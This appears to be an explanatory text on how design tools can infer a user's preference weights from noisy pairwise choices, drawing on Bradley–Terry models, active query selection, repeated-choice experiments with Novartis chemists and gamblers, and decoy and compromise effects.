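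These counts hold only if the designer judges the pumps afresh each time. A designer who repeats an earlier answer from memory supplies no new information.

### How strongly the designer prefers it

To learn the weights, the tool also has to learn how large the gaps are, and a single pick reveals almost nothing about that. Xing measured both kinds of information in an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gap was known in every trial. One pick carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Either bar was equally likely to be the closer one, so people were about as likely to pick the first bar when the gap was large as when it was small. The size of a gap can be inferred only from how often people pick the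 worse option over many answers.

Fisher information measures how precisely the answers pin down the gap. One way to derive it starts from the share of queries in which the designer picks A. After n answers, this share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The tool converts the share into a gap using the Bradley–Terry curve, which has a slope of βp(1 − p). Dividing the error in the share by the slope gives the error in the gap:

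standard error of the gap = √(p(1 − p)/n) / (βp(1 − p)) = 1 / √(n × β²p(1 − p))

The Fisher information is one divided by the square of this standard error, so each answer contributes β²p(1 − p). For pumps A and B at β = 1, that is 0.197 per answer, so 100 answers give an estimate of the gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.23.

For a fixed gap, a designer with a higher β has a larger factor β², but also a p closer to 100%, which makes p(1 − p) smaller. The product β²p(1 − p) is largest when βΔ is about 2.4, where the designer picks the better option about 92% of the time.

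| βΔ | How often the designer picks the better option | Bits per pick about which option is better | Answers needed for a standard error of 10% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.002 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.59 | 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.94 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.999 | 22,000 |

A steadier designer always reveals more about which option is better, but the strength of the preference is hard to measure when choices are either very noisy or very consistent. At βΔ = 0.1, the noise hides the gap between the options. At βΔ = 10, the designer picks the worse option about once in 22,000 queries, and the tool can't estimate the size of the gap until the designer makes such a mistake. This is the dithering effect again, and the table shows how much noise is best for measuring the gap.

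A tool can't change its designer's β, but it can change the gap by showing different pumps. If two pumps differ only in efficiency, the tool learns most about the efficiency weight when βΔ is 2.4. With a weight of 2 and β = 1, that means a difference of 1.2 points. Pumps that differ in several attributes can be more informative, because large differences can cancel. If one pump has 2 more points of efficiency and 4 fewer of lightness than another, and the lightness weight is 1, the designer is indifferent between them, but a small change in the efficiency weight would noticeably shift the odds. If the lightness weight is already known, this query gives about nine times as much information about the efficiency weight as the best query that varies efficiency alone. The designer would also be indifferent between two nearly identical pumps, but that answer would reveal almost nothing about either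 weight because the pumps' attributes hardly differ.

### Other errors that can help

Errors other than random noise can also make a person's goals easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people who move around small artificial worlds and collect rewards. Each world had ten states, and in each state the person chose between two actions with partly random results. Three of the states gave a reward, which could take any of four values, so there were 64 possible combinations of rewards. A learner was given an exact model of how the simulated person made decisions, and it used up to 30 moves to calculate the probability of each combination.

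The researchers compared a perfectly rational person with eight kinds of irrational person. Some chose noisily, as in the logit model. Others expected too much good luck, overestimated their control over chance events or looked only a few moves ahead. After 30 moves, seven of the eight kinds, each at its best setting, led to better inferences than the rational person did. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses, modelled on prospect theory.

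A driving simulation in the same paper shows how this can happen. The driver had one of four possible sets of goals, so the learner began with two bits of uncertainty. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the goals were, because the same plan happened to be best for all four sets, and the learner gained less than 0.01 bits. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough and merged otherwise, so the learner gained about one bit.

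The learner benefited only if it modelled the right kind of irrationality. When it treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial estimates. Modelling the right kind of bias often worked better than assuming plain noise, even when the bias's exact strength was unknown.

Chan and colleagues used simulations because experimenters can't choose which irrationality a person has. Real people show a mixture of biases, some of which may be undiscovered, and there is no independent record of their true goals to check an inference against. The simulations therefore can't show how informative real errors are, or whether a learner could work out which errors a particular person makes. They also scored each bias at its best setting, which may be far from how real people behave.

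A further limitation for design tools is that an engineer who picks between two finished pumps isn't planning a series of moves, so errors such as short-sighted planning have no direct counterpart. Random noise does carry over, and the paper proves that in some simple choices between two actions, as with a fixed list of pumps, only a noisy person reveals how strong their preferences are.

### Halving and averaging

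The number of answers needed also depends on whether the tool can use each answer to choose the next query. Suppose it again offers a choice between one extra point of efficiency and t extra points of lightness. The designer with weights of 2 and 1 switches from efficiency to lightness at t = 2, but the tool starts with only a range for that switching point, from 0 to 5. If the designer never errs, the tool can set t to 2.5, use the answer to determine which half of the range contains the switching point, set t to the middle of that half, and so on. Each answer supplies a full bit and halves the range, so five answers locate the switching point to within 0.08 and ten to within 0.0025.

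A similar method works for some designers who make errors. *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, by Castro and Nowak, covers the case where the error rate stays below 50% by a fixed margin, even next to the switching point. The tool starts with a probability distribution over possible switching points and asks about the value of t at its median. After each answer it raises the probability of one side and lowers that of the other, without ruling either out. With a variant of this method, the error in the estimated switching point provably shrinks exponentially with the number of answers. If 10% of answers were wrong at every value of t, each answer would supply at most 0.53 bits, so the range could halve about once every two answers.

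In the Bradley–Terry model, the error rate rises as t approaches 2, where the two offers are equally attractive and each answer is a coin toss. With β = 1, each answer near this switching point carries a Fisher information of 1/4 about the point's position, so n answers give a standard error of 2/√n. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 answers, and reaching 0.05 takes 1,600. If the designer never made errors, doubling the precision would take only one more answer.

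Castro and Nowak prove that no method of choosing queries can beat this 1/√n rate when the answers fade steadily to 50–50 near the switching point and the tool doesn't know the exact curve that the probabilities follow. Their results imply that, under the same conditions, randomly scattered queries shrink the error in the switching point only as 1/∛n, so halving it takes eight times as many answers instead of four.

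Choosing queries has a much smaller advantage when the curve is known to be logistic. Answers to queries far from the switching point then also help locate it, because the formula relates them to its position, and random queries also achieve the 1/√n rate. In the example, drawing t at random between 0 and 5 takes only about one and a half times as many answers as always asking near the switching point.

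### Random queries and chosen queries

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, extend the comparison to utilities with any number of weighted attributes. They study both predicting which option the person truly prefers in new queries and recovering the weights. When queries are drawn at random and the answers contain noise of the usual kinds, including Bradley–Terry and Thurstone, no method can efficiently learn to predict preferences for every query distribution. For some distributions, even unlimited error-free answers to random queries don't reveal the weights.

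Both results depend on extreme sources of queries. To prove the prediction result, Ge and colleagues imagine a source that always shows the same pair of options, so nearly tied that the person's answers are almost random. As the gap between the options shrinks, the number of answers needed grows without limit. This measure of success also counts a wrong prediction as a full error even when the person would barely notice the difference between the options. Ge and colleagues show that efficient prediction becomes possible if the random queries are spread out enough to make near-ties uncommon.

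In the proof about weights, one option in every pair is better on every attribute. Anyone who likes both efficiency and lightness picks that option, whatever weights they give the two. Such pairs are rarer when there are more attributes. If each attribute is equally likely to favour either option, independently of the others, one option is better on every attribute in half of all pairs with two attributes, but in 1 pair in 512 with ten. A catalogue in which the expensive pumps are better at everything would come closer to the worst case.

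Random errors remove this second obstacle, because if the noise is known to be Bradley–Terry, a tool can recover the weights from how often the designer picks the worse option. Building on work by Zhu and colleagues, Ge and colleagues show that maximum likelihood works well for Bradley–Terry and some similar noise when the queries are random and their attribute differences vary in every direction. With m attributes and n answers, the error in the weights shrinks roughly as √(m/n).

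If the tool can construct its own queries and the designer never errs, it can find the weights by halving the range of each in turn. The number of answers needed grows as m × log(√m/ε), where ε is the permitted error. If the designer's answers are noisy, Ge and colleagues' method repeats each query many times and uses the majority answer.

The paper concludes that under Bradley–Terry noise this method needs far fewer answers than random queries, but its theorem doesn't support this. The last queries for each weight compare nearly tied options. With ten attributes that each range from 0 to 1, weights that sum to 1, β = 1 and ε = 0.05, the tool has to distinguish a 50.4% share of answers from an even split. The number of answers needed grows at least as fast as m/ε², which is also the rate for well-spread random queries. The clearer advantage of choosing queries is that a tool can avoid both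 of the worst cases, which are asking about the same near-tie repeatedly and relying on pairs in which one option is better on every attribute.

### Estimating a whole catalogue

In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) derive minimax bounds (bounds on the worst-case error of the best possible method) for tools that work without attribute scores and decide in advance which pairs to show. With d options and n answers, the sum of the squared errors is at best proportional to d²/(β²n), so the typical error in one option's utility is proportional to √(d/n)/β. Twice as many options therefore require twice as many answers for the same accuracy per option.

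A tool achieves this rate only if it spreads its queries well, for example by comparing every option with every other or comparing all of them with a single reference option. If it arranges the options in a chain and compares only neighbours, the total squared error grows at least as fast as d³/n. The same happens if only one query links two large groups of options. Shah and colleagues tested several arrangements by asking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge the areas of circles, people's ages and the distances between cities. In general, comparing all pairs gave the smallest errors and the chain gave the largest.

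The bounds assume a known limit on how large the utilities can be. Without one, the worst-case error is unlimited, because the tool can't measure a gap so large that the designer never makes a mistake. They also give only a rate of growth. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) states the constants for a related measure of error. Even when no utility is further than 1/β from the average, the upper and lower bounds for Bradley–Terry differ by a factor of more than 100,000, so a tool's builder can't use them to decide whether to plan for 50 answers or 5,000. In the 2015 simulations, which used Thurstone's model with a noise level of 1, the total squared error was at most about nine times d²/n.

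The designer could give each pump a numerical score instead of picking one. Under Thurstone's model, we can calculate how much information a pick loses compared with a direct reading of the designer's momentary impression of the gap between the pumps. For closely matched options, the pick keeps 2/π, or 64%, of the Fisher information. If the true gap is twice the standard deviation of the noise in the designer's impression, the pick keeps only 13%.

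People's scores and picks aren't equally noisy. Shah and colleagues ran seven tasks with 100 workers each. In each task, about half the workers compared items and the rest scored them. Workers who compared two circles got the order of the areas wrong 6% of the time, while the other workers' numerical estimates put the circles in the wrong order 17% of the time. Picks had the lower error rate in six of the seven tasks and were faster in all seven. The exception was a task about advertising taglines. It had no right answer, so the researchers measured disagreement between workers, which was 44% for picks and 42% for scores. Most of the tasks concerned facts such as ages and distances, so the results are only indirect evidence about tastes.

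### Why queries get harder near the best design

As a session goes on, a tool discards the weak candidates and compares the strong ones with each other. These have similar utilities, so βΔ shrinks and the number of answers needed to separate two designs grows as 1/(βΔ)². The problem is worse when designs vary continuously, because utility is usually almost flat around its peak. Halving the distance between the best design and a nearby one reduces their utility gap to a quarter, so telling them apart takes about sixteen times as many answers.

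Under some rules for choosing queries, even the first query offers options that are hard to distinguish. Bıyık and colleagues describe a household robot that has to learn how fast its user wants it to move, on a scale from 0 to 10 metres per second. If the robot chooses its query to eliminate half of the possibilities, it asks the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. This would be an excellent query for a user who never errs, but a real user can hardly tell the two speeds apart.

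The paper proves that one popular rule of this type, called volume removal, gives its highest possible rating to a query with two identical options. The rule favours queries whose answers are hard to predict, and a choice between identical options is as unpredictable as a coin toss. A rule based on expected information rates the same query zero, because the answer would be just as unpredictable if the robot knew the user's utilities.

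Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules with 15 people in simulated tasks and 12 people using a physical robot. Each participant answered 15 queries from each rule, in random order. Participants found the information-based queries easier, and in the simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those queries.

In the robot example, a better query can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. Suppose the user's utility is −(speed − 5.1)² and β = 1. If the user chooses between speeds of 4.9 and 5.1, the utility gap is 0.04 and they pick the better speed 51% of the time. By Xing's bound, the robot needs at least about 2,000 answers to find the better speed with 5% error. If the user chooses between 3 and 7, the gap is 0.8, they pick the better speed 69% of the time, and the bound is only 6 answers. Both queries test whether the best speed is above or below 5,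 but the wide query relies on the assumption that utility falls equally fast on either side of its peak. If the user dislikes excessive speed more than slowness, the robot may put the peak on the wrong side of 5, however many answers it collects.

A wrong pick also loses less when two options are close. If the tool accepts one pick, the expected loss is the gap multiplied by the chance of error, Δ(1 − p). This is at most 0.28/β for any gap, and about 0.05/β at βΔ = 0.1. A tool that only has to recommend a good pump can therefore leave such near-ties unresolved.

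## How consistent experts are when asked twice

How much a pick reveals depends on the designer's accuracy. Nobody can check that accuracy directly when the pick is a matter of taste, but researchers can show someone the same query twice and count how often the two picks agree. Some of the most relevant evidence comes from medicinal chemists, who decide which molecules are worth developing into drugs. Their choices are more like an engineer's choice between pumps than most tasks in laboratory experiments are.

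### Repeated picks at Novartis

For *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) collected more than 5,000 picks from 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis over several months. Each time, the researchers showed a chemist two molecules and asked which one the chemist would follow up early in the search for a new drug. They kept the question vague to get quick, intuitive answers.

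Before the main collection they held two preliminary rounds, with 9 chemists in the first and 14 in the second. Every chemist in a round answered the same 200 queries, plus 20 repeats that appeared in random order and with the molecules in random positions on the screen. The researchers measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

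Someone who picks at random will match their earlier pick half the time, which gives a kappa of about 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. The chemists' average kappa was 0.60 in the first round and 0.59 in the second, which means that about 80% of their repeated picks agreed, six tenths of the way from 50% to 100%.

The paper also lists percentages of agreement, which average about 90% and seem to contradict this. The figures are consistent if the percentages count single answers instead of pairs. A chemist who reverses 3 of 19 repeated picks would then have 3 inconsistent answers out of 38, or 92% agreement, although only 84% of the repeats agree. Chemists listed at 92% have kappas just under 0.7, which match 84% agreement between repeats.

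Kappas for individual chemists ranged from 0.16 to 1. One chemist repeated every pick in both rounds, while another's kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.69. With about 20 repeats each, an individual kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.18, so much of this spread may be due to chance. The chemists showed no clear preference for one side of the screen. The share of picks on one side ranged from 47% to 57%, about what chance would produce in 220 picks.

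Different chemists agreed with each other less often than they agreed with themselves. The kappa between chemists was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second, or about 70% and 66% agreement. If they had shared the same preferences and differed only through random error, they would have agreed with each other about 80% of the time, as often as they agreed with themselves. Assuming one error rate for every pair, the lower agreement implies that two chemists truly preferred different molecules in about one query in six in the first round and almost one in four in the second.

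After the first round, some chemists complained about "plague vs. cholera" pairs, in which both molecules contained groups known to be toxic. The researchers removed such molecules before the second round, but agreement did not improve.

### From agreement to bits

Suppose that a chemist picks the molecule they prefer with the same probability q in every query, independently each time. Two picks agree if both match the preference or if both go against it, so

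q² + (1 − q)² = 0.8

The solution is q = 0.89. By the formula for bits per pick, each answer gives 0.49 bits about which molecule the chemist prefers, about half as much as an error-free answer. In the Bradley–Terry model, an accuracy of 89% corresponds to a βΔ of about 2.1, close to the 2.4 at which a pick gives the most information about the size of a given gap.

The estimate assumes that every query is equally hard. Suppose instead that the chemist is certain about 60% of pairs and picks at random for the other 40%. Repeated picks would still agree 80% of the time, but average accuracy would be 80% instead of 89%. If a tool can't tell which pairs the chemist is certain about, each pick gives it only 0.28 bits of information about which molecule is better.

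Memory also distorts the estimate. If the chemist recognises a fifth of the repeated pairs and gives the same answers again, 80% agreement overall means only 75% agreement on the other pairs.

| How the 80% agreement could arise | Average accuracy of a pick | Bits about which option is better |
|---|---|---|
| Same error rate for every pair | 89% | 0.49 |
| Certain about 60% of pairs, coin toss for the rest | 80% | 0.28 |
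| Same error rate, 20% of repeats answered from memory | 85% | 0.40 |
| Same error rate, 50% of repeats answered from memory | 72% | 0.15 |

The result also depends on which pairs the researchers chose. Choung and colleagues sorted their molecules into 1,000 groups by structure and paired molecules from different groups, so the two options usually differed greatly. The same chemists would probably reverse more of their picks near the end of a design session, when the remaining candidates resemble each other.

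### Predicting a chemist's picks

For the main collection, Choung and colleagues dropped the repeats, showed each pair of molecules to only one chemist and treated all 35 chemists as a single source of answers. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model in which a neural network calculates a molecule's utility from its structure. Real differences in taste between chemists therefore entered the model as noise, as in Bradley's example of the two pork tasters.

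The researchers measured the model's predictions by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Given one query in which the chemist picked the molecule on the left and another in which the chemist picked the one on the right, AUROC is the probability that the model rates the left-hand molecule's chances higher in the first query. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. On picks that the researchers had held back from training, AUROC rose from 0.60 with 1,000 pairs to over 0.74 with 5,000, and it was still rising when data collection ended.

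The model's AUROC levelled off at about 0.75 on the preliminary rounds. The researchers suggest that the small number of pairs may explain this, but disagreement between chemists may also contribute. Under the equal-error assumption, 70% agreement between chemists means that each pick matches their common preference 82% of the time, and 66% agreement means 78%. A model that predicted this common preference perfectly, but did not account for differences between chemists, would then have an AUROC of about 0.82 or 0.78 if every chemist's pick counted separately. More pooled data could therefore add little. A separate model for each chemist would have a higher ceiling, about 0.89, but far fewer picks to train on.

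The learned utilities contained information that standard formulas lacked, since none of the usual computed properties, including a common score for how drug-like a molecule is, correlated with them above 0.4. But when the researchers used the model to guide a molecule-generating program, pushing the utility beyond the training range produced odd or chemically invalid structures. A design tool that searches for the highest predicted utility faces the same risk, however consistent its users are.

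General-purpose language models did much worse at predicting the picks. Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025), in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, tested leading models on 1,000 of the Novartis pairs as part of a benchmark called ChemBench. The models often did no better than guessing, even though the best model answered almost twice as many of the benchmark's other questions correctly as the best chemist in the study. Noise in the picks can't explain this failure, since a small network trained on 5,000 picks could predict many of the answers. The language models may not have captured the chemists' preferences, or the format may have hindered them, because they received each molecule as a string of text. The tests used models from 2024, so they don't show how well current ones would do.

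### What chemists think they are choosing by

In an earlier Novartis study, *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012) tested chemists' consistency and self-knowledge. They asked 19 chemists to go through about 4,000 fragments, small molecules that can serve as starting points for drugs, and select those they would be willing to develop. The fragments came in eight batches over two months, and 227 of them appeared in more than one batch.

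The researchers compared selections using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. Someone who accepts a fixed share of fragments at random scores about 0.33 against their own earlier selections. The chemists averaged 0.52. A chemist who accepts half of the fragments and scores 0.52 gives the same verdict on about 68% of repeats. That is a kappa of 0.37, well below the 0.6 in the later study.

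Choung and colleagues argue that people who judge items one at a time anchor on whatever standard they started with, and that comparing pairs avoids this problem. Memory could also explain the difference, because repeats appeared in separate batches in the 2012 study but within a single round in the later one.

Similarity between chemists averaged only 0.28. One chemist accepted 7% of the fragments and another 97%, and those who said they selected only the best fragments accepted far fewer than those who said they excluded only the worst. At least three quarters of the chemists agreed on 8% of the fragments, and they rejected most of these.

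Kutchukian and colleagues then built statistical models to find which types of property predicted each chemist's selections. They considered 14 types, including size, polarity and the arrangement of rings. For most chemists, one or two were enough. The chemists afterwards said they had considered eight on average, and the types they named had no systematic relation to the ones that predicted their choices. Size was the best predictor of one chemist's selections, yet that chemist didn't mention it. Another had written down a list of criteria before starting and used it throughout. In the model of that chemist's selections, the items about rings were predictive, but there was no sign of several others.

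The researchers checked whether their method overlooked weaker influences by testing it on simulated chemists whose rules they knew and who made errors 5% of the time. The method could identify at least four properties. Even so, the chemists' reports may have been more accurate than they appear. The researchers had already removed fragments with undesirable structures or poor solubility, and a requirement that every remaining fragment meets can't affect the selections.

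Chemists also used the same property in opposite ways. Two of them relied on the arrangement of rings, but one favoured certain fused three-ring structures that the other rejected. Asking each of them which properties mattered would produce similar answers and miss the disagreement. *Towards Interpretable Models of Chemist Preferences for Human-in-the-Loop Assisted Drug Discovery* (Nahal, Heinonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes models that break a chemist's like-or-dislike answers down into readable features, partly so that project teams can check those answers for bias and inconsistency.

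### Repeated choices between gambles

Economists and psychologists have been asking people the same question twice for longer, mostly about gambles. In 1949 the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychologist Philip Nogee began testing Harvard students and members of the Massachusetts National Guard. According to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, 15 people took part. Each had to accept or refuse bets on rolling a better hand of poker dice than the one shown on a card. Losing cost 5 cents, and winning paid a varying amount.

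Mosteller and Nogee knew from Thurstone's work that people's answers would fluctuate, and they used this fluctuation to measure utility. They looked for the prize at which a person accepted a bet half the time, and took this as the point of indifference. They set the utility of refusing at 0 and that of losing 5 cents at −1. Suppose a bet offered a one-in-three chance of winning 12 cents and a two-in-three chance of losing 5 cents. If a person accepted it half the time, 12 cents had a utility of 2 for that person, because ⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1 = 0.

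Later experiments with gambles, including one by John Hey and Chris Orme in 1994, often found that people reversed 15% to 30% of their choices when asked the same questions again. If the error rate is the same for every question, 82% to 92% of individual choices match the underlying preference. The Novartis chemists reversed about 20% of their picks, which is within the range found for gambles. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but the chemists' expertise didn't make their picks strikingly consistent.

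People change their answers much more often on hard questions than on easy ones. Agranov and Ortoleva had 80 students choose between pairs of gambles, asking each question three times with other questions in between. In four questions, each gamble had some advantage over the other, and 39% to 51% of the students changed their answer at least once. In the other six, one gamble was clearly better, and only 0% to 6% did. When a student changes their answer, two of the three possible pairs of answers disagree, so the reversal rate was 26% to 34% for the hard questions and at most 4% for the others.

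The size of the utility gap can't fully explain this pattern. One of the easy questions offered a choice between 17 tokens for certain and a gamble that paid 17 or 18 tokens with equal probability. A token was worth 5 cents, so the gap was tiny, yet 94% of the students never changed their answer. If errors depended only on the gap, as in the Bradley–Terry model, these choices should have been nearly random. But the gamble never paid less than the certain option and sometimes paid more, so the choice involved no trade-off.

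Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated the experiment and found that switching was related to conflicts between prominent features of the gambles, such as the chances of extreme outcomes. Task difficulty did not explain the switching. Experts may likewise choose one pump over another nearly every time if it is slightly more efficient and otherwise identical. A tool that uses one β for every query would then overestimate that small gap relative to the gaps in queries that involve a trade-off.

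### Varying an answer on purpose

Some reversals are deliberate. When Agranov and Ortoleva repeated questions in a row, 71% of their students still gave differing answers to at least one. Most of these students later said they had done so deliberately, often to hedge or diversify. Yet only one randomly chosen round counted for payment, so they were not building a portfolio of gambles. In another part of the experiment, 29% of the students chose at least once to pay a token for a simulated coin flip to decide for them. When the researchers repeated one of the hard questions with a new group at ten times the stakes, half still changed their answer.

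The experiment can't exclude every other explanation, since a person's utilities might fluctuate even between identical questions a few seconds apart. But a standard random-utility model for gambles, in which people maximise expected utility at each moment, can't explain why anyone would pay for a coin flip.

*Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), a later survey of such experiments, also describes evidence from outside the laboratory. Applicants to German universities had to submit several rankings at the same time, and a random draw decided which one counted. About 14% submitted inconsistent rankings, although they had no strategic reason to do so. The survey treats deliberate randomising as one cause of inconsistency, alongside mistakes and changing preferences.

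Another experiment in the survey let people choose the probability of receiving each option. When one option was an equal chance of $20 or nothing and the other was a certain amount, people on average wanted to randomise for every certain amount between $5.30 and $12. If they split their picks evenly throughout that range, a fitted Bradley–Terry model would put the value of the bet at the midpoint, $8.65, with a low β to account for the spread. More answers would narrow the estimate, even though the person may have no single value for the bet. The share of picks would converge on the mixture the person wants, which need not reflect any difference in utility.

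A design tool's instructions may affect how often this happens. An engineer who thinks of the queries as exploration has more reason to try both pumps than one who believes that each pick is a final purchase, although the gambling experiments suggest that some people would mix their picks even in the second case.

### Errors that repetition misses

All these tests detect errors that vary between repeats. An error that occurs the same way both times makes a person look consistent. Suppose again that small grey type leads the designer to weight efficiency at 1, the same as lightness, instead of 2. One pump has 2 more points of efficiency, and the other has 3 more points of lightness. The efficient pump is truly better by 1, but the designer sees it as worse by 1. At β = 1 they pick it 27% of the time instead of 73%. Their repeated picks agree 61% of the time with or without this error, so kappa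 does not reveal that the typical answer has reversed.

The dice experiment may have had an error of this kind. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, objected that almost every question was a choice between playing and not playing. Anyone who enjoyed gambling for its own sake would accept more bets, and the calculated utility of the money would then include that enjoyment. Repeating the questions for months could not have revealed the problem. Davidson and colleagues mostly offered a choice between two gambles, so that the pleasure of playing would cancel out.

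Agreement between chemists doesn't show that their judgments are right either. Chemists with similar training may share a mistaken belief about which molecules succeed, which would raise the kappa between them. The chemist who unknowingly selected by size might have had good reason to, or might have been following a habit. Either way, applying the same rule steadily would produce similar selections on every repeat.

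Researchers can detect some systematic errors by changing a condition between repeats. The Novartis rounds randomised the molecules' positions, so a chemist who always clicked on the left would have agreed with their earlier picks only about half the time, giving a kappa near 0. Researchers couldn't detect a bias caused by the wording of the question this way, because the wording stayed the same throughout each round.

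## Choices that change with the options on display

Between repeats of a query, researchers can also change which other options the person sees. The logit model assumes that adding an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged. This is Luce's axiom, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Other random-utility models can drop this assumption, but they all require a weaker condition called regularity, which says that adding an option can't increase how often an existing option is chosen. Experiments have found violations of both conditions.

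### What the models rule out

McFadden warned that independence of irrelevant alternatives fails when two options are nearly identical. Suppose pump B comes in blue and green, and the designer doesn't care about colour. The designer will still pick A 73% of the time and divide the other 27% between the two versions of B. At β = 1, however, the logit model predicts that offering B in both colours will cut A's share from 73% to 58%, as adding pump C did. A random-utility model can reproduce the designer's choices if both versions of B share the same random term, because their utilities then rise and fall together. The example therefore counts against the logit model but not against fixed utilities with noise.

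Regularity is harder to give up. If B has the highest total of utility and noise among three pumps on some occasion, it would also have been chosen over A alone. So adding the third pump can't make people choose B more often, whatever the distribution of the random terms and however they are correlated. This assumes only that the utilities and the random terms don't depend on which options the tool shows.

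Now suppose the tool adds pump E, which is heavier and less efficient than B but still lighter than A. Marketing researchers call such an option a decoy. Nobody has a reason to pick E over B, but seeing E may make B look better.

| | Pump A | Pump B | Pump E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency score | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Lightness score | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Utility | 10 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Share of picks without E | 73% | 27% | – |
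| Logit prediction with E | 72% | 26% | 2% |
| Share of picks if E works as a decoy | 64% | 36% | 0% |

In the last row, people choose B 36% of the time when E is on display, but only 27% of the time when the choice is between A and B alone. No fixed utilities with random noise can produce both figures. A tool that fitted the logit model to answers to the three-pump query would estimate the gap between A and B at 0.58 instead of 1, and more answers would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. A decoy that resembled A would make the estimate too high.

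### The attraction effect

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, found this pattern in an experiment in which 153 business students chose among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, camera film and television sets, each described by two attributes. In one question, students chose between a six-pack of beer for $1.80 with a quality rating of 50 and another for $2.60 with a rating of 70. Some students also saw a third for $1.80 with a rating of 40, which was worse than the first but cheaper than the second.

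Adding a decoy raised the share of the option that outclassed it by 9.2 percentage points on average, an increase researchers now call the attraction effect. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. Regularity, the rule that adding an option never raises the share of an existing one, failed in 18 of 24 comparisons. Only about 2% of choices went to the decoys.

Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. About 20% of their picks switched between the two main options, which is within the usual range when people repeat a choice between the same gambles. Random error should produce equally many switches in each direction, but in 69 cases the student picked the favoured option only when the decoy was present, compared with 40 cases of the reverse. Most of the inconsistency therefore looked like ordinary noise, and a smaller part looked systematic. Huber and colleagues suspect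 the effect was weaker in this comparison because some students repeated their earlier answers.

They also tried several positions for the decoy to find out why it worked. The beer rated 40 widens the range of quality on display from 20 points to 30, which may make the 20-point difference between the main options seem less important. A beer rated 30 widens the range further, so it should have had a stronger effect if this were the whole explanation, but both decoys raised the target's share by about 13 points. A decoy that cost $2.20 and matched the cheap beer's quality left the range unchanged and raised the share by only 4 points.

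### The compromise effect

People also tend to favour an option when it lies between two others. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked 372 students to choose between products such as two calculator batteries. One lasted 12 hours with a 2% chance of corrosion, and the other lasted 14 hours with a 4% chance. The questionnaire also described a third battery that students couldn't choose. When the third battery lasted 10 hours with no risk of corrosion, the 12-hour battery was in the middle and 66% of students picked it. When the third battery lasted 16 hours with a 6% risk, the 14-hour battery was in the middle and only 40% picked the 12-hour one.

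The students could choose between the same two batteries in both versions, so a random-utility model predicts the same shares. But with β set to 1, a Bradley–Terry fit would put the 12-hour battery ahead by 0.66 in one version and behind by 0.41 in the other, so the direction of the preference depended on a battery that nobody could choose.

Across 11 such comparisons, an option's share was 17.5 percentage points higher on average when it was in the middle, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of them. Simonson argues that people who are unsure how to trade one attribute against another look for a choice they can justify. A middle option seems safe, and an option plainly better than a decoy is easy to justify.

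To test this, Simonson told half the students that their classmates would evaluate their choices. The attraction effect was about 17 points larger in this group, but the compromise effect hardly changed. The first result may matter for engineers, who must often defend a design to colleagues.

Simonson also added terms for an option's position to the logit model. Among students whose answers were confidential, outclassing a decoy raised an option's log-odds by 1.17, which multiplies its odds by 3.2. Being in the middle raised them by 0.63, which nearly doubles the odds. A design tool could include similar terms to keep the display from distorting the weights. It would have to show each pump in several positions to separate a liking for the pump from a liking for the middle.

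### Numbers, pictures and products

The attraction effect is much less reliable outside the format of most early experiments, in which every attribute was a number. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Frederick, Lee and Baskin tested whether the effect persists when people can see or taste the options.

In one experiment, 791 people chose between a 73% chance of winning $12 and a 28% chance of winning $33. The decoy was a 28% chance of winning $30. When the probabilities appeared as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. When they appeared as the shaded part of a wheel, the share rose only from 34% to 35%. The results were similar in an experiment with television sets. With numerical ratings of picture quality, a decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57%. With photographs, the share fell from 53% to 35%, though chance could explain a fall of that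 size.

Frederick and colleagues grouped their results by how people learned about the options:

| How people learned about the options | Studies with a significant attraction effect |
|---|---|
| Numbers only | 4 of 5 |
| Numbers with a picture or description | 2 of 5 |
| Direct experience or perception of at least one attribute | 0 of 27 |

Frederick and colleagues also tried to repeat well-known results. In an earlier classroom experiment with 59 MBA students, adding a print-only magazine subscription to the options raised the share who chose a print-and-web subscription at the same price from 43% to 72%. Frederick and colleagues found no such effect among 515 picnickers or in an online survey of about 2,000 people.

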